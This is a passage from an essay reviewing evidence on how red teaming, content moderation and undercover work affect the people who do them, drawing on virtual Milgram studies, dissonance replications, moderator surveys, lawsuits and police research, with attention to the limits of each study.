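Distress is less surprising in people who are themselves insulted than in testers who know they are harming nobody. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) tested whether people become distressed by harm they know is simulated in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. In Milgram's original experiments in the 1960s, people believed they were giving a stranger an electric shock whenever he got a memory question wrong. In the virtual version, 34 people at University College London gave up to 20 shocks of rising voltage to a computer-generated woman, knowing that neither she nor the shocks were real.

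Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman throughout. She showed growing discomfort, shouted for the experiment to stop, and finally slumped forward. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start, then a screen hid her and her answers appeared as text.

Six of the 23 participants who could see the woman stopped early, and 12 said they had wanted to. Everyone in the text group gave all the shocks, and only one had wanted to stop. In earlier virtual-reality studies that Slater and colleagues had run with hundreds of people, almost nobody had withdrawn except because of motion sickness. When the woman failed to answer near the end, people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight people who could see her read the question again, as if she might not have heard.

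Among those who could see her, the average heart rate also rose, from 70 beats a minute at rest to 74 early in the session and 78 at the end. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal that rises with sweating, was higher than in the text group, mainly during the later shocks, when she was protesting. Some participants said they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

Knowing that the victim is imaginary therefore may not keep testers calm. But most red teaming happens in text, and the text group reacted much less. Pendse and colleagues point out that even this group showed significant stress compared with its resting measurements. That is true of the start of the session, when the average heart rate rose from 78 to 82 beats per minute, but by the end it was back to 79. Reading aloud and operating an unfamiliar machine could explain this short rise. The text group's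 own ratings of symptoms such as trembling and sweating did not rise significantly.

The experiment doesn't prove that text is harmless, because the woman in the text group never protested. It is unclear whether people were calmer because they could not see her or because she did not complain, and Slater and colleagues say they don't know what effect written protests would have had. A chatbot can produce written pleas or screams, as the LessWrong researcher's small models appeared to do. The groups were also small, and the researchers call their assignment of people to groups "arbitrary", which may not mean random.

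The comparison also fits some kinds of red teaming better than others, and it fits best when the red teamer bullies the model itself. When Dana plays the husband, the chatbot is more like an accomplice, and the wife never appears in the conversation to ask him to stop.

A critic quoted in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, thought the virtual version could traumatise people. Because of this risk, Slater and colleagues brought the woman back at the end to say "Nothing happened, I'm fine", and checked participants for ill effects. Their measurements all come from the session, so they show ten minutes of stress but not whether it lasted.

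### Doing it and watching it

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) came closer to separating the effects of acting out harm from those of seeing it. Some participants carried out five pretend attacks, such as firing a disabled handgun in a man's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Others watched an experimenter do the same. A third group made similar movements without the violence, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

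The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels tightened, a common sign of feeling threatened. While they waited, this measure rose by an average of 75 units in people about to act out an attack, 34 in those about to watch one and 29 in those about to do something harmless. Because the rise was much smaller before a harmless action, nerves about having to do something can't fully explain the difference. This is good evidence that acting out harm can affect the body more than seeing it, even when everyone knows the harm is fake.

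Yet the people who attacked and those who watched did not differ in how bad they said they felt. A company that relied on mood questionnaires would have concluded that the two tasks were equally stressful, and it might have been right. A few minutes of tightened blood vessels is not an injury, and nobody knows whether it leads to one.

Cushman and colleagues think people learn to dislike the physical movements of violence because those movements usually hurt someone. They add that signing a torture order may not trigger the same reaction, since it is only handwriting. By that reasoning, typing a cruel message should not trigger it either. People in the virtual shock experiment only turned a dial and pressed a button, but they saw a suffering face. A tester at a keyboard usually makes no violent movement and sees no face, so both experiments are more worrying for people who test voice models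 or animated characters than for Dana.

In *Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Theatrical Representations of Aggressive Behavior*, Berceanu, Matu and Macavei (2020) randomly assigned 40 Romanian drama students to perform or watch a scene. In it, one office worker bullies another until the victim stabs the bully with a pencil. Half the pairs of performers acted the scene out, and half sat at a table and recounted it in alternating monologues.

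Scores for depressed mood rose more when performers acted the violence out than when they recounted it. This supports the idea that enactment matters, although the acted version also had slaps, thrown coffee and a more realistic scene. Overall, performers and spectators did not differ significantly on any mood scale, but performers reported positive emotions about the violent moments more often. Berceanu and colleagues suggest that rehearsal may turn disgust into enjoyment, as some researchers have proposed for soldiers who get used to killing. Another possible explanation is that drama students like performing. With ten performers in each version and no measurements after that day, the experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it is another case of people feeling worse while enjoying themselves.

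### Arguing for something one doesn't believe

Role-play might also change a tester's opinions, even without causing distress. To get a chatbot to help the controlling husband, Dana has to think of reasons why he is entitled to know where his wife is. Psychologists have studied this kind of exercise since the 1950s.

In two early experiments, Irving Janis and Bert King had people make speeches for a view they disagreed with. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises the finding that people who improvised a speech moved towards its position more than people who heard a speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought that people who have to invent arguments convince themselves. If so, the risk comes from composing the husband's messages, and a tester who pastes in ready-made prompts should largely avoid it.

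Festinger and Carlsmith offered a different explanation, cognitive dissonance. They had male students at Stanford spend an hour refilling a tray with spools and turning pegs, then paid some of them to tell the next participant, who was really working for the experimenters, that it had been fun. Students who had not lied rated the tasks at −0.45 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 to lie and +1.35 for those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but that students paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they more or less meant what they said.

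The evidence for this has not held up well. Festinger and Carlsmith kept 20 students in each group and excluded 11 others. Two of the 11 had told the woman the truth, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain; all three were in the $1 group. They hadn't told the lie properly, which was a reason to exclude them, but removing the people who resist most makes the rest look easier to persuade.

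Later researchers mostly dropped the money and instead reminded some people that they were free to refuse. Small studies using this method found large effects. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Two groups of students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. One group was told that the choice to write was completely theirs, and the other was simply told to do it. A third group wrote about other policies.

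Being free to refuse made no difference to attitudes (d = −0.03) or to how uncomfortable people felt, but arguing for the policy did shift attitudes. Students who argued for it by choice became more favourable by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. They still averaged only 2.6 out of 9, well short of supporting higher fees. The two groups' final attitudes differed by a d of 0.26. This d compares different people, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.08 for distress in the Korean study.

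The students also felt more conflicted when arguing against their own views (d = 0.58). The most conflicted students ended up least favourable to the policy, although dissonance theory implies that this discomfort pushes people to change their minds. These students may have been the most opposed to it from the start. Still, the finding suggests that unease is a poor warning sign of changing opinions, and that a tester who feels fine might be changing their mind more than one who feels torn.

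The dispute about choice is not fully settled. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data and found that attitudes shifted only among students who said they had felt free to refuse. That would matter for volunteer red teamers, who choose the work. But the students gave these ratings after writing their essays, and those who had warmed to the policy might have remembered the task as more voluntary. The random assignment to choice or no choice is better evidence, and it showed no effect of choice on attitudes.

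A small shift in opinion seems plausible for someone who argues as a manipulator all day. Self-persuasion explains the results of the large replication at least as well as dissonance does, and a tester invents arguments for hours, while the students had five minutes. Nobody knows whether the shifts add up. They might level off after the first morning, or Dana might tire of the husband's excuses and end up despising him more.

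There are also reasons to expect Dana's views to change less than the students' did. The students believed that a real committee would read their arguments, whereas Dana is helping to stop anyone from acting on the husband's. People probably hold firmer views on abuse than on fees. Dana's report also has to explain why the chatbot's answer is dangerous, which amounts to writing an essay for the other side. If self-persuasion works, writing that explanation should undo some of the damage, and a company that has other staff write it would lose a safeguard that requires no extra work.

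### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares reading, eliciting and enacting the same harmful text. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981) used a similar design, with a control group, a group passively exposed to the material and a group that role-played. An experiment on red teaming could randomly assign testers to groups and match them in threes.

The *enactor* would play the husband and write every message. The *elicitor* would receive those messages, send them to the chatbot and get the replies, without playing the husband. The *reader* would see only the finished conversation. If the researchers switched off the randomness in the chatbot's answers, the same messages should nearly always produce the same replies, so all three would see almost identical material and nobody would need to be deceived. A control group would do an equally fiddly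 but harmless task, such as getting the chatbot to make arithmetic mistakes.

If all the harm comes from reading disturbing text, enactors, elicitors and readers should fare equally badly. If causing the text to be produced also does harm, elicitors should fare worse than readers. If enactors fare worse still, the additional harm would come from playing the part and thinking up the words. Having some enactors play a victim instead would help separate the effects of guilt from those of a blurring of self and role.

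Testers would need to do the work for several weeks and answer questions beforehand, after each session, the next morning, and one, three and six months after the work ended. The morning questions are needed because Tagliabue cried the day after a euphoric session. Researchers should ask separately about guilt, fear and exhaustion, and also about sleep and opinions of the behaviour in the role-play. An interviewer who doesn't know which group a person was in could check for clinical disorders.

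Each group would need roughly 175 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups, which is about the size of the attitude effect in the large replication. That is 700 people in total, including the control group, or more than twice as many as Anthropic's 324 attackers. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take only about 63 people per group, or around 250 in total. Either study would be expensive for a university but fairly cheap for a large AI company.

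Companies that already give testers abusive material could randomly assign tasks among staff who agree to this and can stop without penalty. Giving 500 strangers weeks of such material solely for research would be hard to justify. Researchers would have to keep following people who stopped and count them in their original group, because studying only those who stayed could make the most harmful task look like the safest.

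## Content moderators: surveys, clinical interviews and court cases

Nobody has run that experiment, but content moderators are like its readers in that they see harmful material without creating it. By one estimate, about 100,000 people did this work commercially in 2021. They are the best-studied group with this kind of repeated exposure, so they are the natural place to look for its effects over months or years.

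*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examined moderators' mental health in two groups. The researchers recruited 166 moderators through international contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They were under 28 on average, and most earned $30,000 a year or less. They typically spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had dealt with images or accounts of child abuse.

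The second group, who lived around Seattle, included 19 moderators and, for comparison, 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see anything upsetting. The two sets were similar in age, income and education. Everyone in the study filled in questionnaires, but only the Seattle participants also had diagnostic interviews, conducted by trained interviewers supervised by clinical psychologists.

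| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US support and labelling workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaire** | | | |
| Probable PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| **Interview** | | | |
| Current PTSD | No interviews | 1 person | Nobody |
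| Current mood disorder | No interviews | 3 people | Nobody |
| Major depression in the past | No interviews | 11 people | 7 people |

Five of the Seattle moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of the 19. That rate, about 5%, is within the range Gauthier and colleagues quote for the general population, 0.2% to 8.4% over a year, although with so few people the true rate could be between almost nothing and about 26%. The questionnaire also asks about trauma at any time of life, so a moderator might score highly because of something unrelated to work, such as a car crash.

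Gauthier and colleagues write at one point that about half of the international sample probably had PTSD, but that figure (47.8%) excludes the 76 people who reported no qualifying trauma. The rate of probable PTSD in the whole sample was 25.9%.

The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's, with a d of 1.50. The averages were 5.6 and 0.04 on a scale that goes up to 80. Twenty-six people average 0.04 if one of them scores 1 and the rest score 0, and only one person in the comparison group had seen anything at work that might count as trauma. The other 25 apparently scored 0 because they had no work trauma to be asked about, whatever other symptoms they had. The moderators' symptoms were mild, and the effect size is large largely because of the scoring.

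The results for depression are more worrying, but also fragile. Gauthier and colleagues describe the US moderators as eight times more likely than the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. Only three people had one, all of them moderators, so the ratio must depend on a statistical adjustment. A single case in the comparison group would have cut it to about four. If the three cases had fallen at random among the 45 people, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression or mood disorders.

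Physical symptoms such as headaches, stomach trouble and low energy were the most common complaint in both groups of moderators. An employer who looked only for PTSD would miss most of the people who felt unwell.

Gauthier and colleagues say their research does not show that moderation causes mental health problems, only that it may put some workers at higher risk. They assessed nobody before the job began, and some of the 11 moderators with past major depression may have had it before they started moderating. They also collected data between 2021 and 2024, partly during the pandemic. The comparison group worked in customer support, which is stressful too, so comparing moderators with people in a calmer job might have shown a bigger difference.

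### Who still had symptoms three months later

Gauthier and colleagues also looked for early predictors of later symptoms in the Seattle group. The strongest was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Someone one standard deviation above average on this measure scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on both PTSD and depression symptoms three months later. Avoidant coping, such as giving up or drinking to get through a bad time, also predicted both. Ongoing stress predicted depression but not PTSD.

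Hours of distressing content, workplace culture and the number of intrusive memories predicted neither outcome. Working conditions may still matter, because only about 40 people took part in the follow-up and more than half of the original group were support and labelling workers. Poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression when the researchers measured both at the same time.

The predictions also don't appear to adjust for how ill people were to begin with. A moderator who was already depressed in June would probably have thought "I'm a loser" then and might well still have been depressed in September. In that case, the thoughts would have predicted the depression without causing it. Such thoughts may still help an employer or a colleague notice who needs help. Microsoft paid for the research but had no part in the design or analysis. A technology company might welcome the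 idea that moderators' own thinking is the problem, but Gauthier and colleagues call for changes to the work.

The finding about negative thoughts could be important for red teamers because self-discrepancy theory predicts that skilled testers will come to think badly of themselves. Nobody has tested whether such thoughts lead to later symptoms in red teamers.

The finding about coping is harder to apply. Gauthier and colleagues count playing video games as avoidance, which would include the Tetris that the red teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study relied on, along with walks. But ten minutes of Tetris after a bad session is very different from drinking every evening, and a questionnaire that puts them in the same category can't show whether both are harmful.

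### More than half in distress

An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, is the usual source for the claim that more than half of moderators have clinical levels of distress. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 who started it, 188 completed the Core-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, and 167 finished the whole survey. Respondents had been moderating for more than four years on average, and about 63% worked in the UK or elsewhere in Europe.

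Core-10 scores run from 0 to 40, and 10 or below is outside the clinical range. Spence and colleagues report that 53.0% of participants scored over 11 and that 47.6% scored at least 13, a level associated with clinical depression. Only 6.9% scored in the "healthy" range, but many of the others had low levels of distress that do not count as clinical.

The 53.0% is therefore the share of a self-selected group who scored above a screening threshold in one week, not a rate of PTSD or any other diagnosis. Moderators who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, or too exhausted to do so. A later survey by some of the same researchers, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, had similar findings among 160 moderators from a technology company's pool, so how the first group was recruited probably doesn't fully explain the results.

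Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, those exposed daily scored 3.35 points higher on distress than those exposed less than monthly (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 6.10). Symptoms of secondary trauma followed the same pattern, but general wellbeing did not.

The gap shrank from 3.35 points to 1.07 and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for three features of working life. Moderators who could talk to colleagues about difficult material had lower distress, as did those who heard how their work helped users. Those who felt bad about taking breaks had higher distress. Together, the three features explained about 23% of the variation in distress, while frequency of exposure explained about 3%.

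Spence and colleagues conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the effect of exposure. That may be true, but they didn't directly test whether daily exposure does less harm to people with good colleagues than to people without them. The gap would also shrink if the moderators with the most exposure had the worst workplaces. Distress can also come first, since a distressed moderator may stop talking to colleagues and feel guilty about taking breaks.

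Women in the survey scored about two points higher than men. Women also report more distress in the general population, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that moderation is harder on them. But it doesn't support the reasoning of the managers in Ren and colleagues' study who moved women onto pornographic material because the women seemed more "stable".

The two research teams appear to disagree about exposure, because hours of distressing content did not predict symptoms in Gauthier and colleagues' samples. The likely reason is that nearly all their moderators saw such content daily, usually for four hours or less, perhaps because employers limited it. Spence and colleagues could compare moderators who saw it daily with those who saw hardly any. An increase from none to two hours a day might matter a great deal even if an increase from two to three does not. Neither study offers much evidence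 about the effects of raising the limit to seven hours.

### Moderators who came to believe it

Exposure may also change what moderators think is true. In February 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in the Verge on a Facebook moderation site in Phoenix run by the contractor Cognizant. One worker there promoted the idea that the Earth is flat, another had begun to question parts of the history of the Holocaust, and a third no longer believed that the September 11 attacks were terrorism. These accounts describe only a few people, and Newton had no way to know how many of their colleagues saw the same videos and did not believe them.

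A plausible explanation is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it before. Hause Lin and colleagues tested for the effect in working moderators in *Accuracy Prompts Protect Professional Content Moderators from the Illusory Truth Effect* (2024). In a field experiment with 199 employees of a moderation company, seeing false claims at work raised later belief in them by 7.1%. In further experiments, the effect disappeared when people considered whether a claim was accurate as they first read it.

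A 7.1% rise is far from a conversion to flat-Earth belief, and nobody knows whether years of such material would lead to one. The remedy is interesting because a moderator may only have to decide whether a post breaks a rule, and can do that without asking whether it is true. A red teamer who rates outputs for harm could also skip that question. Writing conspiracy theories as well as reading them might add the self-persuasion that Vaidis and colleagues observed in essay writers.

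### What courts have seen

Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator in California, sued the company in 2018 over PTSD she attributed to the work. The case became a class action, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle it. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states. Each was due at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more, up to $50,000 in the worst cases. Lawyers in the case thought as many as half of the moderators might qualify for extra money.

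Facebook admitted no wrongdoing and promised moderators more support. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the payment is weak evidence that the work made people ill. It is no evidence of how many became ill, because moderators did not have to be ill to receive $1,000 and the lawyers' figure of half was a forecast of claims.

In 2024, a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to work. Unlike a settlement, the ruling was an impartial finding about cause, but it concerned only one person.

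The largest set of diagnoses comes from Kenya, where the outsourcing company Sama employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi. After losing their jobs, 185 of them sued Meta, which owns Facebook, and its contractors. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 who volunteered. According to reports of the court filings in December 2024, he classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD.

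That is about 117 people, compared with one current case of any severity among the 19 moderators in Seattle. Some of the difference is probably real, because the Nairobi moderators had much lower pay and the filings describe workers who fainted, vomited or ran from their desks. Some of it must also come from differences in who was assessed, when and why.

Kanyanya, a senior psychiatrist, examined people individually, which should be a better way than a questionnaire to decide whether someone is ill. But the people he examined were suing, and a severe diagnosis would help their case. Even honest claimants may notice and remember more symptoms after months of describing them to a lawyer. The moderators had also lost their jobs, which can cause anxiety and depression by itself.

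If none of the 41 claimants he didn't assess had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would still be 63%. A very large share of his diagnoses would have to be wrong for these moderators to be as healthy as the ones in Seattle. However, his diagnoses can't give a rate for moderators in general, because people who feel fine rarely join a lawsuit about trauma. An examination after the event also can't show how much of an illness came from the job. A court can test that by hearing a rival expert and looking at earlier medical records. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in the country, but that decision was about jurisdiction, not anyone's health.

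Meta and Sama declined to discuss the diagnoses while the case continued. Meta said that it took support for moderators seriously and that its contracts required counselling, round-the-clock on-site help, private healthcare and pay above the local industry standard. It also mentioned tools that blur or mute material. This doesn't contradict Kanyanya, since people can become ill even in a workplace with counsellors. *Content moderator coping strategies*, a survey of moderators, found that support from colleagues was associated with lower distress, but use of wellbeing services was not. People may use those services because they are already distressed, so this doesn't prove the services useless. But a company can't show that its staff are well by listing the support it offers.

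Conditions also vary more than any company's list suggests. OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopedia, describes content workers who get no psychological support, face near-impossible targets and constant surveillance, and have money deducted from their pay.

### People who read other people's chats

Some workers now read conversations with AI systems instead of social media posts. OpenAI was paying for related work before ChatGPT was widely known. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya had helped make the chatbot less toxic. Their employer, Sama, also supplied Facebook's moderators.

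In 2026 the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny group that was responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman called Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that knows its usage policies and can ban the account.

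Investigators at AI companies have only recently begun looking for distressed users. OpenAI's investigators previously searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation but not for signs of self-harm, according to a November 2025 New York Times report that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The surveys of moderators can't show how people cope with this newer task. Someone who reads a suicidal message days after it was sent may feel responsible for not preventing harm, which can lead to moral injury. Moderators can have this experience too, but a private conversation reveals far more about the person than a post does.

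Other people read chats to improve the product. The journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, some of them very personal. Two weeks later, in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (2026), he described contractors who judge images from Microsoft's Copilot. Users had uploaded photographs of real women and asked for shorter skirts or larger breasts. Some requests promoted anorexia, and one contractor wrote that they "recoiled."

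Their job was to choose the image that better carried out each of these requests, not to flag the requests, and their instructions were to trust their gut reaction. Choosing the better version of a degrading picture of a woman helps the model produce more of them, whereas a moderator who deletes such a picture can feel useful afterwards. If feedback about helping users does protect moderators, it is unlikely to protect these contractors. Although they don't write the requests, they are closer to taking part in the harm than ordinary moderators are, or red teamers whose findings lead to a fix. Cox's evidence consists of leaked documents and messages, which show that some contractors were disgusted but not how many, or for how long.

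### How far the comparison goes

Red teamers read much of the same material as moderators, including racist abuse, sexual violence and talk of suicide. Dana has the same kind of exposure when she reads real women's accounts of controlling husbands, and doing so for a red team is no reason to expect it to be harmless. Gauthier and colleagues expect similar risks in red teaming if employers combine repeated exposure with pressure and poor support, though they did not study red teamers.

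Moderators often see real victims, sometimes on video, and may see the same child again the following week, whereas most of the chatbot's output describes people who don't exist. Moderators also usually work longer hours than red teamers, although employers' limits can narrow the gap. A limit of three hours a day, for example, comes to 15 hours over a five-day week, the same as the median for the nine red teamers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed.

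Two smaller results from the international sample may be especially relevant to red teamers. Moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of both PTSD and depression, and red teamers often have to keep their findings confidential. The direction of this link is uncertain, since feeling bad may also lead people to talk less about their work. Among moderators who reported a trauma, those who tended to picture things vividly also had more PTSD symptoms. A red teamer who has to imagine a lonely widower or a frightened wife in enough detail to write a convincing plan is probably good at picturing things. Neither link was significant in the much smaller Seattle sample.

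The percentages for moderators should not be applied to red teamers. Questionnaires and interviews gave different figures even for moderators, and neither can show how ashamed a red teamer might be of having asked for the material.

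## Undercover officers: symptom surveys and interviews

Unlike moderators, undercover police officers play a false part in front of real people, win their trust and then betray it, sometimes over years. This makes them the main source of evidence on how long periods of role-play affect a person, although there isn't much of it. Moretti, Cavagnis and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers*, searched four databases and found 365 records, but only six studies met their criteria. The six came from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and the earliest dates from 1986.

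The reviewers scored each study against a 22-item checklist of what a research paper should report. One study met 19 of the items, and the other five met between 12 and about 14. The checklist measures how fully a paper describes its methods, so a high score doesn't mean the methods were sound. Most of the studies relied on volunteers or whoever was available.

The review also contains mistakes. Its totals of 380 current and 372 former undercover officers add up only if "current" includes 20 officers in Denver and five in England who had all left undercover work. That mistake is harmless, but others change the findings, so the original studies are more reliable where they are available.

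### Honolulu, 1969 to 1981

Farkas's conference paper *Stress in Undercover Policing* (1986) reports a survey of 82 people who had worked undercover for the Honolulu police. The department had asked him about one former officer who showed signs of stress, and he suggested studying the whole group. The officers used false papers, changed their appearance, and saw little of their families and friends. Assignments lasted 13 months on average, and only about 7% of the officers had attended recruit school first.

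The officers rated 21 symptoms as they remembered them from before, during and after the assignment. The table gives the share who said they had a symptom "often" or "always".

| Symptom | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive suspicion | 15.2% | 44.0% | 19.5% |
| Nervous tension or anxiety | 13.3% | 39.0% | 9.6% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 19.4% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Poor sleep | 6.1% | 28.3% | 7.0% |
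| Relationship or marital problems | 11.3% | 27.6% | 14.2% |
| Guilt | 7.2% | 11.0% | 6.9% |

The officers mostly remembered suspicion and tension, as one would expect in people afraid of discovery. Guilt is not near the top of this list, though it should be if moral injury were the main harm. Unlike the other symptoms, loneliness did not fade when the work ended.

Officers who had formed stronger friendships with the criminals they were investigating reported more guilt during the assignment (a correlation of 0.45). About a third of the sample would have found a psychologist useful at the time, and these officers were more likely to say they had acted against deeply held values (0.46). Litz's theory of moral injury would predict both results, but they concern the betrayal of real people.

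In the survey, 52.5% of officers said they had developed psychological problems. The problems began after 5.2 months on average, and Moretti and colleagues recommend close monitoring at around five months. But officers most commonly reported that problems began at two months, and a few late cases can raise an average. A department that waited until month five to monitor closely would miss when problems began for many officers.

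Not being able to talk about the assignment was by far the best predictor of symptoms, accounting for 48% of the variation between officers during the work and 37% afterwards. Changes in relationships with family and friends accounted for only another 5% during the work. The 48% figure is probably too high, because the survey seems to have asked how much stress the secrecy caused, and an officer under a lot of stress for any reason would tend to give a high answer. The analysis also picked out the strongest predictors from a long list, which tends to overstate their strength.

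Farkas found that officers on longer assignments had slightly fewer symptoms. Yet Moretti and colleagues cite his study for the claim that long deployments are an extra psychological burden, and Social Science Space's *Undercover Pressures* (2013) credits him with showing that the risk grows the longer an operation lasts. His finding doesn't mean that long assignments are good for people, because officers who were struggling may have left early, leaving the sturdier ones to serve the longest.

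The review makes a similar mistake when it says that working alone significantly increases the likelihood of psychological difficulties. Officers who worked alone were lonelier than those in groups and thought their families suffered more, but their overall symptom scores were no different. Pairing up red teamers might therefore relieve loneliness without doing much about anything else.

Farkas also checked whether former undercover officers behaved worse once they were back in uniform. He matched 67 of them with 67 colleagues who had never worked undercover and compared their disciplinary records. The authorities had upheld at least one complaint of violent conduct against 7.5% of the former undercover officers and 14.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the fear that playing a criminal permanently worsens a person's behavior. However,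 the comparison left out everyone who had quit the force, and the five survey respondents who had quit reported much more criminal activity undercover than the officers who stayed.

The survey relies entirely on officers' memories. Some were recalling how they had felt more than ten years earlier, and officers who now think of the assignment as a bad time may remember the period before it as better than it was.

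### Whether the harm comes later

Valen Tagliabue, the red teamer who felt euphoric during a long session, cried the next day. If the harm from undercover work is also delayed, but by months or years, surveys of officers still undercover would miss most of it. Moretti and colleagues conclude that serious difficulties often appear only after an operation ends.

Their main evidence is a 2008 survey by Kevin Love and co-workers, the largest of the six studies. It compared 254 current undercover officers, 239 former ones and 578 officers with no undercover experience on a questionnaire about 54 symptoms. Former undercover officers reported the most symptoms, officers with no undercover experience reported fewer, and current undercover officers reported the fewest. Former undercover officers also reported more drug use and more trouble in their marriages and families.

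This is what delayed harm would look like. People might cope while a mistake could get them killed, then break down once they are safe. But delayed harm alone doesn't easily explain why current officers were healthier than colleagues who had never gone undercover. The obvious explanation is that police forces choose hardy people for undercover work, and this selection can explain much more than that one difference.

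Suppose that 500 officers go undercover and the work harms none of them. They are a hardy group, so 10% have bad symptoms, compared with 15% of officers who never go undercover. Suppose also that officers with symptoms tend to leave undercover work, so that 40 of the 50 with symptoms are among the 240 who have left and 10 are among the 260 who remain. The rates would then be about 4% for current undercover officers, 15% for officers who never went undercover and 17% for former undercover officers. The 2008 survey found the same order, which could therefore arise even if the work caused no harm, immediate or delayed.

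Current officers may also have kept quiet about symptoms that could get them removed from the assignment. Leaving could itself be distressing, since an officer who has had a year of excitement and independence goes back to writing traffic tickets. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities because each person answered it only once.

An older Canadian survey suggests the opposite. In 1991 Michel Girodo compared 60 agents who had not yet started undercover work, 35 who were during an operation and 60 who had recently returned to other duties. All three groups had passed the same training, so hardy recruits are a much less likely explanation for the differences. Average scores on a 90-symptom checklist were 41.9 before operations, 103.2 during them and 82.7 afterwards. By Girodo's cut-off, 8% of the first group, 26% of the second and 17% of the third needed psychiatric help.

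Symptoms were therefore highest during the work, as they were in Honolulu. Moretti and colleagues cite this survey as support for delayed harm because scores were higher after operations than before. But this would also be true if the harm occurred during operations and was fading afterward. They report that the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the agents were recovering. The survey also compared three different groups of people rather than following one group over time.

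Current officers were the worst off in Canada but the best off in the 2008 survey, which is hard to explain. One possible reason is that Girodo's current agents were all in the middle of an operation, whereas an officer can hold an undercover post and have a quiet month. The Canadian agents in the third group had also only just returned, so their results are little evidence of how they were doing five years later.

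A. D. Macleod, a psychiatrist in New Zealand, came closest to a long-term study, assessing 37 undercover officers at the end of their deployments and at intervals over the next two years. About 59% returned to normal life without difficulty, and another 24% needed counselling but recovered with only minor problems. The remaining six officers (16%) had serious trouble. One had PTSD, one had major depression, and four struggled to return to their old identity and way of life. Some problems surfaced more than six months after the work ended.

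In the same study, 60% of the officers said they had gained from the experience, for example in confidence. Macleod also found that those who most needed therapy were often the most reluctant to start it. He had helped to select and look after these officers, so he was partly evaluating his own work. He used clinical judgement instead of questionnaires and had no comparison group. Still, a psychiatrist who sees the same person several times over two years should notice more than a questionnaire would show.

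Moretti and colleagues stretch these results in their conclusions. Macleod's 59% figure is for officers who returned to normal life without difficulty, but they present it as the share who "maintained operational effectiveness" while undercover. Directly after describing the 2008 survey, they list PTSD among the problems that emerge after deployment, but a symptom questionnaire can't diagnose PTSD, and Macleod found only one case. They also suggest that effects may last for decades, though they admit that the six studies provide little evidence about life after retirement.

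Together, the studies suggest that symptoms usually peak during the work and then mostly fade, though a minority of officers have trouble that lasts or arrives late. A delay is most plausible for moral injury. CREST's *Understanding moral injury in police online child sex crime investigators*, an article from a British research centre on security threats, explains that moral injury is tied more strongly to emotions that develop after an event than to those felt at the time. Someone may need to stop and think before feeling ashamed. Nobody has shown that red teamers get worse after they finish, but the possibility of a delay is reason enough to check on them some months later.

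### When the part doesn't end with the shift

Actors who mistake a character's thoughts for their own are the usual example of the theory that self and role can blur. Undercover officers should be a better test of it, since they stay in character for longer and can't tell the people around them that they are acting.

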